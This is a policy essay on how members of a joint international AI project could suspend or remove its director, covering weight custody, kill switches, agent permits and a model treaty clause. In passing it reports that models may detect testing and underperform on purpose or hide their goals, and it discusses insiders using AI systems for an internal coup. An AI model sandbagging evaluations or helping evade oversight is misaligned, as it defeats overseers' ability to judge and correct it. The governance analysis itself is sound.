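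That protection is weaker if the head controls something that works without the members' continued help, such as a stock of dangerous material. Withholding money takes months to have an effect, and refusing to deal with the head matters only if the head needs to deal with anyone. Even after a censure motion, the old leadership stays on to handle current business. No head of an international organization seems to have kept control of its resources after the appointment ended, so nobody knows how long the members would need to get them back.

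## Why is the director of an AI project harder to remove?

A dismissed secretary-general who refused to stop working could do little without the members' cooperation. The director of a joint AI project, in which several states develop advanced AI systems together, would depend on the members less. The director could control both the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and the computing power that runs them. Anyone who holds both can use the system without anything else from the members.

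The UN Secretariat's staff can refuse an order, call a journalist or stop working. The director of an AI project may need far fewer people who can do those things, because AI agents could do much of the work. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on instructions, writing and running software as they go, and AI companies already give them much of their work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform, which is roughly the number of people who work for the Secretariat. The comparison is loose, because an agent isn't an employee and many of these probably do small programming jobs.

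No joint AI project exists, so nobody has tried to remove the head of one. The case for treating this position differently rests on arguments about what the AI systems could do and on one episode at a company.

### Less time to react

Member states of the International Criminal Court took almost 27 months to remove Karim Khan, and he stayed in charge for the first twelve. The head of an international organization can do a lot of harm in a year, but mostly by slow means such as bad appointments, wasted money and pressure on witnesses.

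Agents work much faster than people. Before members could vote on José Bustani's dismissal in 2002, they had to spend 24 hours looking for a consensus. In that time, 30,000 agents would work 720,000 hours. On the crude assumption that an agent does as much in an hour as a person, that is about 400 years of full-time work for one person.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project that the US government runs alone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. She recommends letting any technical employee halt a training run at once, because the warning may be very short. She cites one scenario in which an AI system improves itself to far beyond human ability within hours or minutes, which she calls speculative but "not thoroughly rebutted". In her more ordinary example,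 AI systems that do research make development thirty times faster, so people would need to spend at least thirty times as many hours reviewing the work. A council of ambassadors that meets a few times a year can't review work at that pace.

Members could stop the project while they decide about the director, but this would be riskier than pausing a chemical weapons inspectorate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American AI models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The Court's members took slightly longer than that to vote on Khan after the investigators' report. A project that paused for as long could lose its entire lead to a rival that kept working. Members therefore have a reason to let the work continue under a director they suspect.

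### Evidence that only insiders can read

Investigators can find out whether a bank president gave a subordinate improper pay rises by reading the payroll and interviewing the people involved. The director of an AI project might be accused of having a system trained to favor the director's orders, and investigators would have to look for proof in the code, the training data and the system's behavior in tests. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors in an AI data center would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computing from forbidden computing.

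Tests may not settle the question either. She cites evidence that models can learn to tell when someone is testing them, which would let them underperform on purpose or hide their goals.

Technical staff would probably notice trouble first, but they work for the director. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a protected channel that would let them object anonymously and have a representative argue their case. She notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using similar channels in American agencies. Members could hire outside experts, but a project large enough to matter would already employ many of the qualified people. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so prominence in the field doesn't guarantee that someone understands these risks. A director could also turn investigators away on security grounds, and the security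 concerns would often be valid.

An AI project can also make misconduct easier to prove. The judges who advised on Khan's case had only a written record of disputed accounts of private events. A project that recorded every instruction to its AI agents could give investigators a fuller account than a human office keeps, as long as the director could not edit the record.

### Work that continues after the vote

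When members dismissed Bustani, his deputy took over and the secretariat carried on. Human staff learn that their boss has gone and start obeying the new one. AI agents act on the instructions and access they already have, and a vote to dismiss the director changes neither. Somebody has to cancel the director's passwords, stop the running tasks and check what the agents have left behind.

Usually the delay would do no harm, since most agents would be testing software that the project wanted anyway. It would be dangerous if the director had expected the vote and given instructions beforehand, for example to lock out the other administrators or copy the weights to computers elsewhere. Nobody can take back stolen weights, as Hastings-Woodhouse observes, so members could win the vote and then face a former director who has their most powerful system.

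Good security can make an outside order harder to carry out. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to cut the project's data centers off from outside networks, which rules out a remote off switch. A US president who ordered a halt would have to go through one designated person inside. Hastings-Woodhouse would rotate this duty among senior staff and keep whoever holds it away from the AI system, in case it learned to manipulate people. The rotation helps, but if the director appoints the senior staff, an order to stop the director's work will always go to one of the director's appointees.

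### An office worth capturing

A government that gained control of a UN Secretary-General through bribery, threats or gratitude would get some favorable reports and a few jobs for its nationals. The director of a leading AI project could give that government a copy of the model weights, or make the systems favor its interests without the other members knowing.

*The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. This depends on AI progress accelerating enormously once AI systems do the research, which may not happen. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the series and describes it as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

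Even a much less valuable AI project would have far more at stake than any earlier dispute. The unpaid American contribution in Bustani's dispute was six million euros. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates that a European AI research institution would need 30 to 35 billion euros for its first three years.

States would therefore try harder to install a friendly director and keep one in office. They would also try harder to remove an unfriendly one, if necessary with a false accusation. Making removal easy wouldn't solve the problem, because the state most eager to dismiss an honest director may be the one that wants the AI systems for itself.

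### Two treaties with a power of recall

Two recent draft treaties on AI would let a council recall the director. The earlier draft is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a director-general with a four-year term, renewable once. A council of fifteen states would appoint the director-general by a two-thirds majority and could recall them by the same majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, other states would elect the remaining ten members, and no member would have a veto.

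The draft doesn't specify whether the two-thirds applies to all members or only to those who vote. If it means all fifteen, a recall takes ten votes, so the ten elected members could dismiss a director-general against the wishes of all five permanent members, but only if all ten agreed. If it means those who vote, and only the minimum of ten attend, seven votes are enough. The United States and China seem very unlikely to accept either version for an agency that polices their AI industries.

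Under the draft, the council should seek consensus on matters of substance and the director-general should help it do so, with no exception for recall. The director-general can also create and disband the agency's technical divisions, including the one for legal affairs and compliance, so a director-general who feared an inquiry could abolish the office most likely to start it.

The later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares both work. It gives the power of recall to an executive council that at first consists only of the United States and China. New decisions need consensus, and without it nothing changes, so either government could keep a director-general whom the other wanted to dismiss. The council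 can expand, but each new member could also block a recall.

Each council member can also veto decisions of the technical body that the director-general runs. If the United States protected a director-general who favored it, China could not dismiss them but could block much of what they tried to do. The veto is less useful against two of the director-general's powers. In an emergency, the director-general can change some limits on AI training immediately, and the council does not have to approve the change for thirty days. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, details of the technical body's tests on new AI models also stay secret unless the director-general thinks that releasing them is necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. The council might therefore have to judge a director-general who decides what the public learns about the evidence.

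In both drafts, the article on the director-general lists no grounds for recall and provides no right to a hearing or power of suspension. Scher and colleagues explain their choice of council members in detail but do not discuss recall. They modelled the council on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors. That agency's founding treaty has no rule for removing its director general, so even a bare power of recall goes further than that treaty.

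Both organizations would restrict AI, not build it. Their inspectors would track chips and check that nobody exceeded the limits on training. The MIRI draft would require governments to hand over copies of some permitted models on request, so the director-general might hold the weights of those models. The director-general would not hold the weights of the most advanced systems, because the treaty forbids anyone to train them.

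This difference matters most when members disagree. If the United States and China can't agree on whether to remove the director-general of a treaty agency, the limits on AI stay in force and the treaty still serves its purpose. In a project that builds AI, the same deadlock would leave a disputed director in charge of systems that keep running. The recall rules in these drafts are therefore a poor model for a joint project, even if they suit the agencies they were written for.

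### Proposals for a project that builds AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes. The treaty lists major decisions, such as when to release a model, that would need two-thirds of the votes. All other decisions would need a simple majority.

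The draft treaty does not provide for a director or include a removal clause. If members appointed a director anyway, dismissal would not be on the list of major decisions, so the United States could dismiss the director by itself, and all the other members together could not. The director would therefore have a strong reason to treat American wishes as instructions.

The person in daily command might not be an international official, because the project would contract one or more companies to develop the AI. Choosing the company is a major decision, so replacing it presumably is too, which would let the United States block a replacement. But the company's chief executive would answer to its board. Unless the contract gave governments a say in removing the chief executive, the most important removal rule would be in the company's bylaws.

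The Centre for Future Generations has costed a "CERN for AI", a research institution named after the physics laboratory. *Building CERN for AI* proposes that a board of member-state representatives guard the institution's mission, two independent boards of experts advise it, and member countries have ultimate control. The think tank recommends setting it up as a joint undertaking, a type of partnership under EU law. Existing joint undertakings generally have a fairly ordinary clause that lets the governing board remove the executive director on a proposal from the European Commission.

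The blueprint also recommends choosing founding leaders with international reputations who can attract talent and handle the politics. This is sensible advice for starting an institution, but members would find such a leader very hard to dismiss, since the best researchers may have come because of that person.

Hastings-Woodhouse pays more attention than the others to insiders who resist. She would have Congress create a board of technical experts that could forbid the project to train a larger model or use a new one internally, and she deliberately limits the board to questions of technical safety. She also wants the government to plan for an "internal coup", in which people inside the project use its systems to seize power, and she thinks that stopping one might take emergency shutdowns or military intervention. Her paper has no procedure for dismissing the project's head, so the government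 would have a way to stop a dangerous model and a last resort against a rebellion, but nothing designed for a director who was only hiding things.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, who it thought was hiding things. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote without stating a ground. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. Their published reason was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and then resigned from the company.

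Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the announcement. Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, soon supported Altman's return, so on Sunday they replaced her as well. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on 21 November the company announced that Altman would return, under a new board that included only one of the four directors who had voted against him.

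The dismissal was valid under the company's rules. A law firm that OpenAI later hired to review it found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, according to the company's summary in March 2024. The board lost because the employees and the supplier of computing power sided with Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

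The board acted abruptly and in secret because the directors expected Altman to undermine them if he found out their plan. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in a 2024 interview that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. Much of the material came from Murati, and he had not checked all of it himself. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

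The directors were supposed to supervise Altman, but they depended on his subordinates for evidence and could not investigate without warning him. Because they acted in secret, they had not prepared a case that the staff would believe. Their published reason was about as vague as the "lack of confidence" that the tribunal criticized in Bustani's case, and the employees rejected it.

If the director of a joint AI project lost a vote, the member state that housed most of the computers could do what Microsoft did and offer jobs to the director and the staff. It would have the computing power to make the offer credible. But governments would have some advantages over OpenAI's directors. In Forethought's plan, members agree to stop training the most advanced models outside the project, so researchers who left would find it harder to continue the same work elsewhere.

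Sam Altman got his job back at OpenAI with the help of his staff's threat to leave, not by using AI systems. If AI agents had been doing most of OpenAI's work, that threat would have been weaker, and the board might have won. The same change would help a bad director, because employees would have less power to stop a dangerous one by leaving.

### The case for an ordinary clause

Sceptics can reply that AI systems need buildings, chips and large amounts of electricity, all on some state's territory. Scher and colleagues base their treaty on this fact. The most advanced AI development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, so governments can find and monitor the sites. A dismissed director who kept giving orders to 30,000 agents would lose them once the police shut down the site or the power company cut the supply. A secretary-general's authority is harder to take away because it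 consists mainly of other people's respect.

Members could also set up their means of control in advance. Under Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding member could use kill switches on the project's data centers, half of which would be outside the United States. If technically feasible, each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founding members to agree. Forethought proposes these measures to stop the United States from taking over the project, but they would also stop a director from doing so.

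States also routinely dismiss people who command dangerous things. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces in Korea, and MacArthur handed over his command and went home. On this view, an AI project needs a clause that lets its board dismiss the director at will, as the World Bank's board can dismiss its president, and a government willing to enforce that clause.

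The argument from hardware is strong as long as the states that hold the hardware want the director gone. If the host government has captured the director, the people who could cut the power will be protecting the director. Members elsewhere could shut down their own data centers, but the host would keep the rest. Finke cautiously assumes that states will not hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and treats the case where they do as the favorable one.

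A kill switch only helps members who know in time that they should use it, and the pause would shrink their lead. It also would not stop copies of the model held outside the project. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a director who had already smuggled out the weights could start again on a modest scale. The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to about 16 top-end chips, worth around $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. A director probably could not do much with the largest models on so few chips, but a friendly government could provide more.

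The comparison with MacArthur depends on his soldiers having accepted that the president could replace him. AI agents would need to be built to follow whoever lawfully holds the office, but the engineers who build them would work for the director.

The sceptics are probably right about the early years of a project, when its systems still need close supervision and several governments control the data centers. A clause like CERN's, which lets two-thirds of the members dismiss the director without a stated ground, might then be enough. But the founders have to write the clause at that stage, and it will still apply when the systems are much more powerful. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, wants its institution to become capable of developing the world's most advanced AI. Treaty amendments can take many years to come into force, so the members may still have only the original clause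 when they need to remove a later director.

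## What should the removal clause of an AI project treaty contain?

A clause like CERN's settles who may dismiss the director of a joint AI project. But it doesn't recover the model weights and passwords from a director who refuses to hand them over, so the treaty also needs rules on who holds them.

Suppose the project has fifteen member states, each with one vote on its council, and appointing a director takes ten votes. Every threshold is based on all fifteen members, not only those voting, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against a motion.

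### The grounds

The clause should list serious misconduct as a ground for removal. A drafter could start from the International Criminal Court's definition, which is based on harm to the institution, and add conduct specific to an AI project, such as hiding test results from the council. Illness should be a separate ground, and doctors should establish it.

A breach of the project's safety limits works best as a ground for removal if it is easy to recognize. Scher and colleagues limit training by the number of calculations, partly to avoid arguments over wording. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a project's board to vote by a supermajority at several checkpoints: before training a model, after the main stage of training, before staff use it, and before it gets access to more systems or data. A director who went past a checkpoint without a recorded vote would have broken the limit, whether or not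 the model turned out to be dangerous.

Numerical limits go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a developer under the same cap could reach a level of ability that originally required 243 times as much computation. The council should therefore be able to change the limits without amending the treaty. Because a subordinate can exceed a limit by mistake, only a knowing or grossly negligent breach should be grounds for removing the director.

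Members would also want to remove a director who refuses to carry out a council decision. But the decision may be unlawful, for example an order to give one member a private copy of the weights. The director could have 48 hours to ask independent fact-finders to review the order, and refusal would become a ground for removal only if they upheld it. If the order is to stop something, however, the director should obey at once and dispute it afterwards, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a delay in stopping a dangerous system.

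Whether to allow removal for loss of confidence is a harder question. If the treaty doesn't allow it, governments that merely want someone else have a reason to invent a charge. If eight votes are enough, the director depends on the favor of a bare majority. A threshold of twelve votes, with no ground required, would let members remove a director they could no longer work with but protect one who had annoyed only some of them. Judgment 2232 probably wouldn't prevent this, since the treaty would expressly grant the power.

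Once independent fact-finders have established one of the listed grounds, eight votes should be enough to remove the director. Eight members would then have to withhold their votes to save the director, whereas any one member of ITER can block a removal.

### Calling the council and suspending the director

The director should have no part in calling or chairing a meeting about removal. Any three members could have the right to call a meeting and propose removal, which would stop a chair friendly to the director from blocking a case. Three hostile governments could then call meetings constantly, but a meeting that ends without a vote does the director little harm.

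Members also need a way to contact each other without going through the director's staff. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, the system that sends urgent intelligence to the US president and other officials simultaneously. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, and officials still practise delivering them in under ten minutes. She proposes it for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities, but a council could also use it for an emergency vote.

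Suspension should take fewer votes than removal, because members have to act before they know the facts. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) recommends a similar scale for research projects, in which more than a third of the governing body could pause the work, more than half could stop it, and more than two-thirds could wind it down. In safety-critical circumstances, one person could order a pause.

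Suppose five of fifteen members can vote to suspend the director. If each member independently has a 50% chance of being convinced on the first day of a real emergency, there is a 94% chance that at least five will be convinced, but only a 50% chance that at least eight will. If a false accusation has a 10% chance of convincing each member, five will suspend an innocent director about 1% of the time. But allied governments don't judge independently, and five of them could suspend an honest director whenever they liked.

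A time limit reduces that danger. The suspension could lapse after seven days unless eight members confirmed it, much as emergency changes lapse after thirty days in the draft by Scher and colleagues. After a lapse, another suspension within a year could require eight votes from the start. An honest director might still be suspended for a week and lose some reputation.

### The fact-finders

Members should appoint the fact-finders before a case arises, which the International Criminal Court's members did not do. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a possible model, the US board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five members, no more than three from the same political party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. An AI project could have a panel of five people from different countries, chosen from a list that the treaty members' scientific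 academies draw up.

If each panelist independently has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. A larger panel would be slightly more accurate, but more people would know the project's secrets.

The panel needs a legal right to see everything. American inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from within, can examine agency records and subpoena information. Scher and colleagues describe a method that could work for secret material. Staff of the treaty body they propose could examine all the code and data for a large training run under supervision, with a log of what they saw and protection against copying. If a developer didn't give them enough access, they could refuse to let the training go ahead.

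Suitable panelists may be scarce. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few people have expertise in both AI and auditing, and governments may refuse to grant security clearances to each other's nationals. A panel that can't see the evidence is worse than none, because its failure to find misconduct would look like an acquittal. Members should therefore settle clearances when they appoint the panelists.

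The treaty should also set the standard of proof. "More likely than not" is defensible, because the director stands to lose a job rather than liberty and the project's AI systems are dangerous. The treaty has to state this standard explicitly, or the ILO Administrative Tribunal might apply its stricter test for staff misconduct.

### Hearing, appeal and succession

The director should be able to answer the evidence before the panel and then speak to the council. A suspended director loses access to the records that might prove innocence, so the director's lawyer needs the same supervised access as the panel. That access slows the case and adds another person who could leak secrets, but without it the hearing would be a formality.

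If an appeal succeeds, the tribunal should award compensation and correct the public record, but never reinstate the director. If judges could restore a director two years later, staff would not know in the meantime whose orders would finally count. However, governments may decide that removing a director is worth the compensation, as they could have done in José Bustani's case. The treaty could make the members that voted for an unlawful removal pay the award, but then the ballot could not be secret.

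The council should also name an acting director and a substitute when it appoints the director. Five members who suspended the director would then have no say over who took charge. Barring the acting director from the permanent post would remove an incentive to oust the director, though it might also deter the most capable candidates. A substitute is worth having because an acting director may side with the suspended one, as OpenAI's interim chief executive soon did with the man she had replaced.

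### Separating the keys from the director

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, recommends giving people access to model weights only while they need it, and having a dedicated team monitor who has access and how they use it. A director manages people and money and has little reason to handle the weights personally.

A custodian appointed by the council could hold the access credentials instead, and the director could not instruct or dismiss the custodian. The custodian could open and close access but not assign the systems work, and the director could assign work but not open access, so misusing the systems would take both of them.

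Nuclear forces have long used a rule of this kind. In an American missile silo, two officers must turn keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft meant to protect models from the most capable intelligence services, applies the same idea to AI companies. Two people would have to approve critical operations on the weights, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times in the areas that house the hardware. The US government standard it builds on suggests rotating the duty among different people to make collusion harder.

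Two-person rules give little protection against whoever is in charge. The missile officers can stop each other from launching, but they aren't supposed to stop a president who orders a launch. Thiergart and colleagues are concerned with spies and disloyal employees, and they leave the choice of custodians to the organization. The council has to choose the custodians, because a director who ran the selection could choose friends.

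Governments have also shared custody with one another. Around 1960 the United States stationed nuclear missiles in Britain that needed two keys to launch, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. American nuclear bombs stored in Europe have coded locks, so anyone who seized one would still need the code. Forethought's plan for encrypted weights is similar. With nine founding members and a two-thirds rule, any six could unlock the weights, and any four could block this by refusing.

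In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among several holders so that a set number of them can recover it together. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point reveals nothing because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. A more complicated curve requires more points.

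Suppose unlocking the weights in the fifteen-member project took ten pieces of the key. Any six members could then block it, and if six pieces disappeared, the weights would be lost for good. If unlocking took five pieces, a loss would be much less likely, but any five governments could run the systems on their own.

Requiring ten approvals would be too slow for daily work, so the rule should cover only the most serious actions, such as copying the weights, starting a very large training run, or changing whose orders the systems follow. Scher and colleagues have a comparable rule for monitored training runs, under which inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing at the site.

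Stopping the systems should be easier than starting them. According to the US government standard, requiring two approvals can be risky when public safety needs an immediate response. Forethought's plan would give every founding member a kill switch, but a government with one could halt the project whenever it disliked a decision. A halt that only one member wants should therefore expire after a few days, and each member should be able to call one only occasionally.

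### What the hardware can and cannot do

Encryption protects a model's weights while nobody is using them. To run the model, a computer has to decrypt the weights, and somebody who controls the computer may be able to copy them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a "secure weight module", tamper-resistant hardware that would guard the weights, and suggests that it could also let governments verify each other's promises about who has access.

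Thiergart and colleagues propose isolating the computers that hold the weights and physically limiting how fast data can leave. If the weights take up two terabytes and the outgoing connection carries one megabyte a second, copying them would take 23 days, which would give a council time to notice and act.

Much of this protection doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to meet their standard by 2028 or 2029, but note that commercial AI chips aren't designed to resist physical attack, which a host state could attempt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights at a few sites, with insider protections that another party can check, but warns that security against the most capable states could take many years. Until then, custody rules would be more likely to delay a determined director or host than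 to stop one.

### Cutting off access

The custodian should cancel the director's credentials as soon as a valid suspension notice arrives, without asking anyone's permission. AI agents might keep working after that, so each could have a permit that expires after 24 hours unless the custodian and the director renew it together. After a suspension, the acting director would renew permits in the director's place, and any agent without a renewed permit would stop within a day.

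A fault in the renewal system would interrupt legitimate work too. Expiry also would not fix a model that someone has trained to favor the old director. The custodian should therefore keep earlier versions of each model so that the project can restore one from before the suspected tampering. Members should rehearse a suspension every few months to find problems, such as a spare password held by the director, before a real suspension.

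Staff should have a duty to ignore a suspended director's orders. Without it, an engineer who refused an order would be taking a personal risk, and one who obeyed could claim to have done nothing wrong. But both sides may claim to be in charge, so the custodian should send every employee a digitally signed notice, and the treaty should protect anyone who relies on it in good faith, even if the tribunal later finds the suspension unlawful.

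### What the host state must do

The police may eventually have to enter a data center, so the treaty can't require the director's consent for entry, as the UN's agreement with the United States requires the Secretary-General's. The host state should have to act within a day of the custodian's request, restrain the director if necessary, and keep the site secure. It should act only on request, because otherwise it could invent an emergency to take over the project.

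The clause should also say when the head's immunity ends and who can waive it. The contract that the World Health Assembly approved in 2022 gives the WHO's Director-General immunity "during the term of this appointment" and doesn't say who can waive it. A dismissed Director-General could therefore argue that the immunity lasts through the six months' notice. At an AI project, that could prevent police from arresting a dismissed head who refused to give up control of the systems.

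The treaty could let the council waive immunity by a vote, but that takes time. It could instead remove immunity automatically for anything a suspended director does with the systems after the notice arrives. A director who stepped aside would not lose immunity. Decisions made before the suspension would stay protected, so a government couldn't prosecute the director for an unwelcome decision just by finding four allies.

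### A model clause

*Author's illustration, for a project with fifteen members and one vote each.*

1. The Council may remove the Director by eight votes if the Panel has found serious misconduct, a knowing or grossly negligent breach of the safety limits, refusal to carry out a lawful decision of the Council, or inability to do the work. Without such a finding, removal takes twelve votes and fourteen days' notice. No member has a veto.
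2. Any three members may convene the Council or propose removal. The Director does not preside and attends only to be heard.
3. Any five members may suspend the Director by notice to the Custodian. The suspension ends after seven days unless eight members confirm it, and after sixty days in any case. Another suspension within a year takes eight votes.
4. The Custodian, whom the Director may not instruct or dismiss, shall cancel the Director's access within one hour of the notice. Staff shall disregard the Director's orders. The first available person on the list that the Council adopted when it appointed the Director becomes Acting Director.
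5. The Panel has five members, may examine every record and system on site, and reports within forty-five days. It makes a finding if three members think the ground more likely than not. The Director may answer the evidence before the Panel and the Council.
6. After a report, the Council may by eight votes impose a lesser measure, including a second signature on the Director's orders.
7. The Tribunal may award compensation and correct the record. It may not reinstate the Director or delay a removal.
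8. Copying model weights, starting a training run above the size that the Council sets, and changing whose orders the systems follow each need the approval of ten members. Any member may halt the systems for up to three days, once every ninety days.
9. Immunity does not cover what a suspended Director does with the project's systems. A host state shall enforce the Custodian's orders at project sites within one day of a request.

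### A large funder attacks an honest director

Suppose one member pays 30% of the budget and asks for an early copy of a new model. The director refuses because releasing it requires approval from ten members, which the funder doesn't have. The funder and four allies suspend the director that day, and the custodian cancels the director's access within the hour. The acting director can't release the copy either, since that still needs ten approvals.

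On day 7, only seven members vote to confirm the suspension, one short, so the director returns. The funder now needs eight votes for another suspension. It proposes removal instead, with a vote on day 21. No panel has made a finding, so removal takes twelve votes, and the funder has to win over five of the eight members that didn't vote to confirm the suspension.

It then threatens to stop paying. The other members would have to raise their contributions by 43% to keep the same budget, and three of them give in. The vote is ten to five for removal, but the director stays. If eight votes could remove a director without a finding, the funder would have needed to win over only one member.

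The clause protects the director but not the budget, so the funder can still carry out its threat to withhold money. Members could require everyone to pay a year in advance, which would give the others time to replace the funder's money. The funder could also halt the systems for three days every quarter, which is a drawback of letting any member stop them in an emergency.

### The fact-finders disagree

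Suppose an engineer reports that the director hid failed safety tests from the council. Six members suspend the director, and eleven confirm the suspension on day 6. The panel reports on day 45. Two panelists think the director probably hid the results, two blame a subordinate, and one thinks the records are too incomplete to say. The panel has made no finding, because a finding requires three panelists to agree.

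Some members expected this and, on day 40, proposed removal without a finding. The council hears the director, then votes on day 58. Ten members vote in favor, three vote against and two abstain, which leaves the motion two votes short. If one more panelist had agreed that the director hid the results, ten votes would have been more than enough.

The suspension ends on day 60, and the director regains access even though two-thirds of the members wanted to dismiss them. The council can require a second signature on the director's orders, which reduces the danger but would probably strain working relations in the project.

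Lowering the threshold to ten would have solved this problem, but it would also have dismissed the honest director, who faced ten hostile votes too. Members could instead extend the inquiry by thirty days when the panel splits, but that helps only if there is more evidence to find. Here the records are missing, so the best remedy is to keep complete logs that the director can't edit.

### The director refuses to leave

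Suppose seven members suspend a director who is at the largest of the project's four data centers. The custodian cancels the director's access within the hour. The director calls the suspension illegal and locks the building with help from some loyal engineers. The other three sites follow the acting director.

At the occupied site, the agents' permits run out within 24 hours. If the hardware works as intended, the director then controls many idle chips and can't unlock the stored weights. If the engineers started copying decrypted weights through the slow connection, they would need 23 days to finish.

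On day 1 the custodian asks the host state for help, and three members propose removal. The police enter on day 2. Thirteen members confirm the suspension on day 6, and thirteen vote for removal on day 15. Thirteen votes are enough without a finding, so nobody has to wait for the panel.

If the host state refuses, the clause can't force it to act. The other members could shut down the remaining sites and stop supplying chips. But the host would still have the building, the hardware and possibly the engineers, and could try to break into the machines or train a new model on them. Spreading the data centers across several countries limits what one host can keep, but a host could still keep the site on its own territory.

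### When the two largest members disagree

The clause is weakest if the project's two largest members disagree about the director and each hosts a large share of the computing power. The other thirteen votes would still decide the matter, but the losing government could refuse to enforce the decision. If that government hosted 40% of the computing power, it could leave with that share, and perhaps with the director.

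Large members might not accept equal votes. Forethought proposes giving the United States 52% of the votes because it considers this necessary to make a project feasible. With that share, the United States could block any removal that requires more than 48% of the votes, and could dismiss the director alone if 52% or less is enough. Forethought would also require two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, which would limit the American power to dismiss but leave the American veto in place. Members might agree to equal votes on removal and weighted votes on everything else.

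A rival design would let either of the two largest members end the director's appointment at any time. An acting director from a third country would take over, and the weights would stay locked until both large members agreed to their use. A director who secretly served one of them would have to deceive the other to keep the job. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets either government's inspector stop a training run alone, but neither government can end the director-general's appointment on its own.

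Two rivals that barely trusted each other would probably prefer this design, because neither could be stuck with a director the other had captured, and a deadlock would leave the systems locked instead of running under a disputed head.

But it would do badly in the honest director's case, because a funder that was one of the two large members could dismiss the director on the first day, and the thirteen smaller members would have no say. Either large member could also stall the project by dismissing one director after another, and the project might lose its lead while they argued. Under the rival design, the director is independent of either large member alone but must still keep both satisfied.

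The fifteen-vote clause therefore suits a group of allies in which several medium-sized states host the computers, while the rival design suits a project run mainly by two adversaries. Governments have so far shown more interest in regulating AI than in building it together. In September 2026, 22 leaders asked UN members to consider an institution that would set standards and verify compliance, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of Australia, Canada and Germany signed, but those of the United States and China did not.
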